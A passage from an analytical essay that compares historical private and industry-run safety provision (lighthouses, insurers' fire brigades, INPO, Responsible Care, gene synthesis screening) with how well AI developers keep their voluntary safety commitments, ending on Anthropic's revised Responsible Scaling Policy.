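A better test is a lighthouse whose owner could not compel payment. Sir John Killigrew, a Cornish landowner, built one at the Lizard, the southern tip of Britain, and hoped to run it on voluntary contributions. According to Trinity House's *Lizard Lighthouse*, the tower was ready by Christmas 1619 and greatly helped sailors, but shipowners gave nothing towards its upkeep. According to Lindberg (2013), in *From Private to Public Provision of Public Goods*, Killigrew testified that many Dutch merchants approved of the light, but they apparently did not pay for it.

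With Killigrew close to bankruptcy, James I imposed a toll of a halfpenny a ton. The shipowners protested so strongly that the Crown withdrew the patent, and the tower came down. The Lizard did not have another lighthouse until 1752.

Later in the century, Sir John Clayton obtained a patent for lights at five sites. According to the World Lighthouse Hub, an enthusiasts' website, he boasted to the Privy Council that 500 shipowners and merchants had promised voluntary contributions. The council therefore gave him no power to compel payment, and his scheme fell well short of five sites.

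A ship did better than these towers. In 1731 David Avery and Robert Hamblin moored a ship with two lanterns at the Nore, a sandbank in the Thames estuary on the way into London. *The lightship in economics* (Candela and Geloso, 2018) shows that Avery and Hamblin had a patent on their invention but no right to compel payment. They left subscription sheets in London's coffee houses and taverns, where shipowners could sign up to pay sixpence a voyage for a ship under 100 tons, a shilling for one up to 200 tons, and one shilling and sixpence for anything larger. These prices were well below most lighthouse dues.

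Candela and Geloso estimate that the lightship cost between £298 and £345 a year to run, in 1832 prices. If every ship they counted had paid, it would have brought in about £675. Avery and Hamblin could therefore tolerate a good deal of free riding, since they would make a profit once they collected more than 44 to 51 per cent of what ships owed.

Trinity House tried to stop Avery and Hamblin within two months, complaining that they were collecting money without authority. The Crown cancelled their patent in the spring of 1732, but the lightship was still working that December, which suggests that they didn't need the patent to run it profitably. Trinity House later took it over. Candela and Geloso conclude that the obstacle to private lights was the guild's hostility rather than free riding.

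The case is the best evidence here for protection under a minimal state, but the evidence is limited. The £675 is an estimate of what ships would have owed, and no surviving accounts show what they paid. A clerk of Trinity House who despised the two men admitted that they collected fees in London, but wrote that only "some" coastal traders subscribed. Trinity House's campaign disrupted the experiment almost from the start, so it is unknown whether merchants would have kept paying for decades.

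The users of each light probably explain much of the difference between the Nore and the Lizard. Ships passing the Nore were mostly going to or from one port, and their owners did business in the same few London coffee houses. Candela and Geloso point out that these coffee houses could blacklist a member who broke an agreement. Ships passing the Lizard were bound for many ports in several countries, and their owners had little reason to care about their reputation with a Cornish landowner. Frontier AI developers resemble the Nore shipowners, since there are few of them and they deal with the same investors, suppliers and employees. The billions of other people whom AI safety would protect are more like the owners of the ships that passed the Lizard.

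Block and Barnett (2009), who defend private provision in *Coase and Bertrand on lighthouses*, could find no lighthouse that made a profit without state support. Charities ran some lighthouses. They argue that profitable lighthouses were still possible because an owner could publicly name shipping lines that refused to pay, or turn off the light when only their ships were nearby. Insurers could also charge more to shipowners who stayed outside a lighthouse club.

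Publicity and insurers could put similar pressure on an AI developer that refused to contribute to safety research. But nobody can exclude the people who did not pay from protection against an AI catastrophe.

### Why Parliament bought out the owners

The private lights worked, but they were expensive. Dunn, Bogart and colleagues (2021), in *Organizations and efficiency in lighthouse provision*, compared them with Trinity House's lights in the early 1830s:

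| Average per light | Private owners | Trinity House |
|---|---|---|
| Dues per ton | 0.71 pence | 0.40 pence |
| Agents' commission for collecting the dues | 10.9% | 8.6% |
| Share of revenue left after running costs | 77% | 45% |

At these rates, a ship of 200 tons paid about 12 shillings to pass a private light and less than seven to pass a Trinity House light. *Organizations and efficiency in public services*, the published version of the study by Bogart, Dunn and colleagues, finds that private lights still charged more after adjusting for location and age. Trinity House spent its surplus on pensions for sailors and their families. Its members were also mostly merchant captains and shipowners, who would have wanted low dues.

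The Crown fixed each lighthouse's toll when it granted the patent. Taylor explains in *Private Property, Public Interest, and the Role of the State* that trade then grew enormously and the owners' incomes grew with it, although a lighthouse costs no more to run when more ships pass. Shipowners and merchants complained of high charges, and reformers came to believe that nobody should make a private profit from such a service at the public's expense.

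Parliament's threats seem to have lowered dues more than its 1836 act did. Bogart and colleagues find that dues fell between 1820 and 1834, while committees were investigating the system, and changed little in the decade around the act. They suggest that Trinity House and some private owners were trying to look efficient before the government intervened. Coase adds that dues fell slowly afterwards because Trinity House had borrowed to buy the private lights and used the dues to repay its debts.

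The economic historian Erik Lindberg argues in *The Market and the Lighthouse* that poor states gave private contractors the privilege of making money from lighthouses in return for taking on the risk of building them, then took over once the business was profitable. But in *The Swedish lighthouse system 1650–1890* (2015), he finds that private builders played only a marginal role in Sweden, where merchants were willing to pay taxes for public lights.

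English harbour authorities funded lights through dues that also covered docks and piers, and a ship could not use the harbour without paying. By the early 1830s they ran about as many lights as Trinity House did. Dunn and colleagues estimate that harbour lights cost 44 per cent less to maintain than comparable lights under other owners, and think the authorities saved money by looking after lights and docks together. But Parliament had given the authorities the right to collect these dues, so these lights too had state backing. Because the authorities charged only ships that entered the harbour, they tended to build smaller lights close to port, which were less useful to passing ships.

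### Fire brigades and thief-catchers

Fire resembles an AI catastrophe more closely than shipwreck does, because one person's carelessness can burn down the neighbours' houses. After the Great Fire of 1666, London companies began to sell fire insurance and hired their own firemen to reduce claims. A fire in an uninsured house could spread to an insured one, so insurers had a reason to put out those fires too, and uninsured owners could free ride.

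An insurer that paid for firemen also protected its competitors' customers, the same problem David Friedman described for national defence. In 1833 the leading London companies dealt with it by merging their brigades into the London Fire Engine Establishment and sharing the cost. They needed no special powers from the state to do this. It worked because a few companies had most of the business, so little of the benefit went to insurers that had not paid.

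The arrangement lasted about three decades. In 1861 a fire in the warehouses of Tooley Street, by the Thames, killed the brigade's chief, James Braidwood, and cost the insurers so much that they asked the government to take over. Parliament created the Metropolitan Fire Brigade, which started work in 1866. Local property taxes and a government grant paid for part of it. Insurers kept contributing, but Parliament now required each of them to pay £35 a year for every £1 million of property it covered in London.

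The insurers' brigade supports the case for a minimal state, because it protected many people who paid nothing. But the insurers protected these people only as far as their own potential losses made it worthwhile, and one extreme fire, at Tooley Street, was enough to make them want to stop. An AI catastrophe would cost insurers far more than that fire did.

Private groups also fought crime. London had no centralised professional police until 1829, and Parliament did not require every county and borough to have a force until 1856. Before then, the victim of a theft usually had to bring the case to court. *Prosecution Associations in Industrial Revolution England* (Koyama, 2012) gives the example of a prosecution in 1829 that cost £6 6s. 8d., about 69 days' wages for a farm labourer.

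A successful prosecution protected everyone else the thief might have robbed and discouraged other thieves. The victim paid for the prosecution but received little of this benefit, so many victims settled privately or did nothing. But people who always prosecuted could gain a reputation that kept thieves away from their own property, though some of those thieves would rob the neighbours instead. Such a reputation was worth most in a small community where thieves knew their victims. In the fast-growing industrial towns, thieves often did not know their victims, so victims had less reason to prosecute.

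Associations for the prosecution of felons were clubs that tried to solve this problem. Members paid a subscription, and the association helped pay to prosecute anyone who robbed them. It also advertised rewards for information in local newspapers, and some associations ran patrols. Koyama describes this as bundling a private good, insurance, with a public good, deterrence. Non-members benefited if there were fewer thieves, but they got no help when they were robbed. Associations charged members different amounts according to how much protection they wanted.

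*The law & economics of private prosecutions in industrial revolution England* (Koyama, 2014) recounts an argument by Friedman that the associations also increased deterrence by committing members in advance to prosecute. Without that commitment, a victim who has already lost a horse may decide that a trial isn't worth the trouble, and thieves can count on that. A developer that promises to pause if a model proves dangerous has a similar problem, because it will have strong reasons to reconsider when that happens.

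The state supplied the laws, judges and courts, and increasingly some of the money. According to London Lives' *Prosecutors and Litigants*, about two-thirds of prosecutors received some compensation for their costs by 1800. The associations therefore had a little more help than a minimal state would give. Koyama judges them partially successful against crime. Nobody can say how much crime they prevented, because there are no estimates of the number of offences before the mid-nineteenth century.

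A mutual insurer for AI developers would similarly combine selling cover to its members with protecting outsiders through its inspections. The associations' example suggests that this can work on a modest scale, but that the protection will be limited because members buy only as much as makes the insurance worth having.

### Asteroids and bomb-grade uranium

Lighthouses, fire brigades and prosecution associations all had customers who stood to benefit themselves. Protection against a danger to the whole world usually has no such customers, so private money for it has come mainly from donors.

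The B612 Foundation, an American charity founded by scientists and former astronauts, announced in 2012 that it would build a space telescope called Sentinel to find asteroids that might hit the Earth. The estimated cost was about $450 million, less than six cents for each person alive, and many billionaires could have paid for it alone. But the foundation raised only a small fraction of that. NASA had agreed to help with communications and tracking, but ended the agreement in 2015 after the project missed its deadlines, and the foundation later abandoned the telescope.

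NASA took on the task with its own telescope, NEO Surveyor, and in 2022 committed to a budget of $1.2 billion and a launch by mid-2028. That is much more than the charity estimated Sentinel would cost, but taxpayers will pay for NEO Surveyor whether or not they care about asteroids.

This case is evidence against expecting donors to supply best-shot goods, since finding asteroids is about as pure an example as exists. It is weaker evidence about a world without a state, because NASA scientists were already planning an asteroid telescope when B612 was asking for money, and a donor who expected the government to pay eventually had less reason to give.

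The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which the broadcaster Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded in 2001, has been more successful with smaller sums. In 2002 the Vinča Institute, a research centre near Belgrade, held about 48 kilograms of poorly secured highly enriched uranium, enough for at least one bomb. The American and Russian governments wanted to move it to Russia. Yugoslavia also wanted help with the site's spent fuel and radioactive waste, but American officials had no authority to pay for that. The charity promised $5 million for the work, and the uranium left in August.

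At Vinča, the donor could pay for something that officials could not. But it supplied none of the soldiers, aircraft or diplomacy needed to take the uranium to Russia. Because governments had already arranged most of the operation, the gift was small compared with the harm that a bomb made from the uranium could do.

In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity, offered $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, for a reserve of nuclear fuel run by the International Atomic Energy Agency. A country that could rely on the reserve would have less reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also produce material for bombs. The offer required governments to give another $100 million within two years. They needed an extension, but by 2009 the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Kuwait had promised enough. The reserve opened in Kazakhstan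 in 2017 and received its fuel in 2019.

A conditional pledge helped raise twice its value for a fuel bank, which was working 13 years after the offer. Most of the money came from taxes. A donor to AI safety could use the same method to get governments to act, but the example is little evidence that AI safety can be provided without them.

The cases differ most in how they dealt with people who would not pay:

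| Case | Who paid | How it dealt with free riders | What the state added | Sense of "without the state" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouses under patent | Shipowners | Compulsory dues at the ports | The power to charge ships | State-backed supply |
| Nore lightship | London shipowners and merchants | Low prices, subscriptions and reputation | No power to compel payment | Minimal state |
| London insurers' fire brigade | Insurers, through premiums | The leading insurers shared the cost | Nothing specific to fire protection | Minimal state |
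| Prosecution associations | Members | Only members got help with their cases | Courts, and refunds of some costs | Minimal state, with some subsidy |
| Sentinel telescope | Donors | It relied on generosity | An offer of technical help | No state, but it failed |
| Vinča and the fuel bank | Donors and governments | The fuel bank's donor required governments to contribute | Most of the money and all the authority | State-backed supply |

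### Private money for AI safety

AI safety research outside the companies depends heavily on a few donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. Another important source is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

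In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropists, started a common fund, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, with a little over $10 million. It is the nearest thing in AI to the insurers' shared fire brigade, but it pays for research grants rather than a working protection service.

Both sums are tiny next to spending on AI itself. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips. Coefficient Giving's $40 million is 0.04 per cent of $100 billion, and the Forum's $10 million is 0.01 per cent. Light dues took between 4 and 7 per cent of the cost of a voyage in the eighteenth-century coal trade, according to research that Bogart and colleagues cite. A 4 per cent charge on $100 billion of AI infrastructure would raise $4 billion, a hundred times Coefficient Giving's sum.

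The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. It leaves out Coefficient Giving's other grants and the safety work that developers do on their own models, for which they publish no comparable cost figures. Good research may also need talented people more than data centres, so matching the industry's spending dollar for dollar would make little sense. But the sums are small compared with what protection would be worth. In the billion-dollar example, $1 billion of safety work was worth $100 billion to the world, and these two sums together would pay for a twentieth of that work.

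Much larger gifts are possible. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. It did not say how it would divide the money or how soon it would spend it. If a tenth went to preventing catastrophes, that $2.5 billion could pay for the billion-dollar project twice over. A single donor on this scale could supply a best-shot good without any tax.

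However, most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, which was about a quarter of the company when the foundation made the commitment. It will have the most to give if OpenAI grows quickly. Such a donor can easily pay for research that makes AI safer to sell, or for defences against other people's misuse, but it has more to lose by paying for work that might show OpenAI should slow down.

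Having a few large payers helped private protection in the past, and AI safety has them too. A few developers could split the cost of research as the London insurers split the cost of firemen. But the insurers bore most of the financial loss when an insured building burned, and shipowners lost their own ships and cargoes when a light failed, so both had a reasonable idea of what protection was worth to them. AI developers would bear only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe, so an agreement among them would still provide too little protection.

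The prosecution associations and harbour authorities could attract payment by offering benefits that they could withhold from anyone who didn't pay. Only some parts of AI safety, such as secure software, testing and insurance, have benefits of this kind.

AI has no general equivalent of compulsory light dues, but one would be fairly easy to collect. Light dues could be collected at ports because every ship had to stop at one. A charge on computing power could be collected in a similar way, because every frontier developer needs large numbers of advanced chips and a data centre to run them in. The charge could pay for safety research without anyone having to work out who benefits from it. The state would have to enforce it, as it did light dues, because developers could otherwise refuse to pay. Coase points out that such charges have an advantage over general taxes, because British shipowners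 pay for lighthouses and so watch the spending closely and oppose waste. AI developers would watch the spending closely too, but they might also oppose research that the public needs more than they do.

None of these precedents shows much about whether private money can pay for restraint. Shipowners, insurers and householders paid for extra protection and carried on with their business, and the lighthouse made shipping safer. Vinča comes closest, because an institute gave up something dangerous in return for help. But its uranium had little commercial value to it, and it wanted to be rid of the waste. A developer that holds back its best model may lose billions of dollars in sales and fall behind its competitors, and no donor has yet paid for anything like that.

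## Whether dangerous industries have policed themselves

Companies have sometimes agreed to restrain themselves without being paid to. Industry groups for American nuclear operators, American chemical manufacturers and companies that make DNA to order have all written safety rules for their members, with very different results.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission on the accident recommended an industry safety body, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published in 2026.

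Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has 22 members. Members' dues provide most of its annual budget of about $110 million. About a third of its technical staff are on loan, mostly from the utilities, typically for 18 to 24 months.

INPO's standards go beyond the federal rules. After a serious incident or a worrying trend, it can issue recommendations that every member must follow. A team visits each plant about every two years. For a full review, 18 to 25 experts watch the operators respond to simulated emergencies and examine areas such as maintenance, training and fire protection. INPO gives each plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and reports the results to the company's chief executive.

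According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), chief executives must also attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those with weak plants explain their problems and how they plan to fix them. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." The executives care about each other's plants because an accident at one could turn the public against all of them, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

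If a company still does not improve, INPO can go to the company's board and eventually suspend its membership. INPO also shares its reports with the industry's collective insurer, and a poor evaluation can raise a plant's premiums. Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

The last resort is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The paper cites Rees's description of the regulator as a "gorilla in the closet".

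Members keep INPO's evaluations confidential and try to keep them out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff would otherwise be less frank, but the secrecy also means the public can't check whether INPO scores plants fairly.

### How much INPO achieved

American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after the Three Mile Island accident and more than 90 per cent of the time by 2010. Significant events, such as the degradation of important safety equipment, fell from an average of 0.44 per plant in 1990 to 0.03 in 2000. The country has not had another accident like Three Mile Island. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, says in Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that INPO made today's safety and reliability possible and that its inspections are far more intrusive than the NRC's.

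It is hard to tell how much of this improvement INPO caused. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, points out that in concentrated industries nearly all firms usually join such a programme at the same time, which leaves almost no outsiders to compare them with. Other things also changed after 1979. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organisation, credits the utilities, the NRC and the adoption of risk-based regulation as well as INPO.

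The lack of another severe accident is weaker evidence than it seems that the plants became safer. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC commissioner's 1985 statement that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50-50. If that estimate was right and the risk never fell, there was still about a one in four chance of having no such accident from 1985 to 2026. The fall in smaller failures is better evidence, because there were enough of them to measure a trend.

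POGO also quotes a senior NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. If so, INPO achieved more on its own than Rees suggests by comparing the NRC to a gorilla. But the utilities could have feared the NRC even if it inspected poorly, because they knew it could close a plant.

INPO was also often pushing its members to do what was in their own interest, because a rule that prevents shutdowns protects the public and saves the owner money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

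### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created a safety programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

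The programme has six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. King and Lenox note that the codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets. A company had to reduce its waste continually, for example, but could choose by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had not expelled anyone for poor performance by the time of their study, partly because competition law limits the penalties that rivals can agree to impose on each other.

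Because many chemical companies did not join, researchers could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, they found no significant effect of membership, but few firms joined or left during the period, so this test could easily have missed one. Total toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so judging the programme by its members'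 progress alone would be misleading.

One weakness of this comparison is that companies that found pollution hardest to reduce may have joined to get help, and would then have lagged behind with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, a company might join because regulators are pressing it to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That pressure does not directly change emissions from its Louisiana plant, so any change there is more likely to be due to the programme.

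Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership cancelled roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. Their earlier draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no difference on average, and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in only some versions of the analysis. But none of these studies found that membership reduced pollution on average.

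The results for accidents are much better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented, or about 15 per cent if the starting rate was the same. Even at the lower estimate, membership would save $180 million a year.

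One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. If that is right, Responsible Care helped companies do what was already in their interest, as INPO did, but could not make them spend money for the benefit of outsiders.

Self-regulation protected chemical companies' reputations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies more after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its members by changing what people think of them instead of solving the problem.

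### What outside certification changed

The industry responded to this criticism. In 2002 it announced a new management system and a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed certification by an outside body.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

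These results suggest that inspection alone does not help much if the rules are weak, because a certifier can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution even if the system achieves little. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that members had cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45 per cent since 2017, while hazardous air pollutants rose by 2 per cent. These industry figures do not show whether membership made a difference, because the report does not compare members with non-members.

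### DNA made to order

Some companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends, so somebody could order parts of a deadly virus. In 2009 five of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and refuse orders they cannot justify. The consortium has since grown to several dozen members, which by its own estimate have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

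Screening by 80 per cent of the industry can fail to stop a would-be attacker, who needs only one seller that does not check. This makes screening a weakest-link good, unlike pollution reduction, where 80 per cent of an industry could remove most of the pollution. Screening also costs money and delays orders, so companies outside the consortium can be cheaper and faster. The consortium can expel a member but cannot stop it from selling DNA.

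Researchers can test screening without waiting for a disaster, which is not true of most ways of preventing rare disasters. In 2023 a group from MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, placed DNA orders that screening should have caught. Most of the companies filled them, including most of the consortium members in the test. An identity check would probably have approved a genuine research group, so the test was better evidence of how companies check sequences than of how they check customers. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that AI design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that screening software often missed. The software's makers then updated it to catch most, but not all, of these variants.

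Governments have relied mainly on guidance and on their power as customers. In 2024 the American government adopted a policy that researchers with federal money should buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, and two American senators, Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, introduced a bill to require it in early 2026. Laws aimed at sellers may still not cover the machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA, much as rules for AI companies may not cover people who run a downloaded model.

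### What separated success from failure

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, one of the researchers who studied Responsible Care, says that successful programmes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, have someone impartial to check compliance, and give members a forum for revising the rules. King and Lenox cite Rees's view that INPO succeeded partly because it had few members and regulation limited competition between them.

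The oil industry's record suggests another condition, that the body that writes the safety rules should not also lobby for the industry. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power. But the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill, found that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobbyist, also wrote standards that the government adopted as regulations. An industry representative told the commission that these standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator". From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both.

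Four conditions matter most for comparing these industries with AI:

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | DNA synthesis | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Yes, 22 | No, about 1,500 | Partly, since there are dozens of members and some outsiders | Yes, for now |
| Others can check what a firm does | Yes, by inspecting its plants | Partly, through public emissions data | Partly, by placing test orders | Partly for released models, hardly at all for training |
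| A credible threat from government | Yes, the NRC can close a plant | Weaker | Weaker | Uncertain |
| No lasting prize for being first | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No |

Three industries are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since nuclear power met all four. But chemical companies had no decisive race to win and still polluted, so removing the race would not be enough by itself.

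The best result in the table came from INPO, a case of state-backed private supply that depended on a public regulator's power to close any plant that ignored it. Responsible Care and the gene synthesis consortium had much less state support, so they are closer to what an industry might do under a minimal state. Their record is poor wherever safety mainly benefits outsiders.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

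An AI equivalent of INPO would have far fewer members than INPO's 22, even if all eight or so companies at or near the frontier had to join. But INPO's membership is stable because running a commercial reactor requires a licence and a very expensive plant, whereas training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year.

AI companies are harder to inspect. Outsiders can test a released model, as the MIT group tested DNA companies, but they cannot see what a developer is training or how it uses its models internally. INPO solves a similar problem by sending engineers from one company to inspect another's plants. Utilities could accept this because they mostly sold electricity in separate areas and had few secrets worth stealing. An engineer inspecting a rival AI laboratory might learn something worth billions of dollars, so developers would probably need an independent auditor, such as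 the one Alaga and Schuett propose.

The threat from government is less certain. American developers need no federal licence to train a model, so no agency can withdraw one as the NRC can withdraw a reactor's. But the administration delayed or restricted two releases in the summer of 2026, which gives developers some reason to fear it. A successful industry body can also weaken the government threat it depends on. According to Camacho, Nieh has defended plans to reduce the NRC's inspections by pointing to the nuclear industry's strong safety culture.

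Frontier AI most clearly fails the last condition. A utility that closes a reactor for repairs loses some income, but no competitor can use the delay to take over the industry for good. An AI developer that pauses may fear that. As the earlier calculations showed, an agreement is very hard to keep if one party can win outright by cheating. Ordinary competition is less of an obstacle. Some American utilities now compete, and INPO says they still share safety information.

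Nuclear power is starting to show how a race affects self-regulation. The Deepwater Horizon commission noted that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the American industry from expanding for more than 30 years, so for most of its history INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body, oversaw companies that were running old plants rather than racing to build new ones. In 2025 the government invited new companies to build advanced reactors, aiming to start some by 4 July 2026. Camacho reports that by April 2026 only one of the nine companies in that programme had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers.

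Some of the other reactor companies have only designs so far and may join INPO later. Oklo said it hoped to join as early as 2026, while Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. But Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that such companies question anything that does not directly contribute to their profits, and that they have not yet seen how INPO's rules improve reliability. AI developers are in a similar position, because slowing down would immediately cost them money and they have no experience of a safety body making them more profitable.

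## Whether AI developers have kept their voluntary promises

AI developers have no body like the nuclear industry's, but since 2023 they have made many safety promises, some to governments and some in their own policies. Nobody could force them to keep most of these promises, so their record is good evidence of what they will do for safety when they have a choice.

### How the companies scored

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. Nine more companies signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its model to find weaknesses. A company earned a point for a question if its own publications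 up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and 11 companies scored nothing for protecting their models' weights. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security, so a zero doesn't prove that it was careless.

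Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. This doesn't show that membership made them more careful, because all six members were among the first to sign the commitments and may already have been doing more of what they promised.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, policies that describe the dangers a company watches for and how it will respond to them. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), the frameworks were due before the Paris summit of February 2025. Twelve companies published one, but six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), did not.

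*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company stated how much risk it would accept. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could have improved a lot by copying their rivals. The researchers gave less credit for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm commitments. They did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

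The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covered a wider range of behaviour. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including how the companies handle accidents and treat whistleblowers.

| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Seoul framework | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
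| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Promised but not published | D− |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Promised but not published | F |

Wang and colleagues gave credit for any adequate evidence of a promised action, while Stelling and colleagues compared new policies with the practices of mature industries. The fall from the first column to the second therefore does not mean that companies became less careful.

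A high score for a framework also doesn't show that the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI had committed to sharing its results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual document describing a model's tests. A draft of xAI's framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the limits for hacking when it came out in July 2025. The final framework, published a month later, had no such limits.

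The most important finding in the 2026 index is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and that several of the index's reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the grading penalises open models. These are good reasons to be cautious about the grades, but anyone can check the finding about pauses by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

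### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The commitment did not depend on what its rivals did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and declines to commit to following the recommendations alone. It promises to delay its work in two situations:

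- It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

A model counts as highly capable if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

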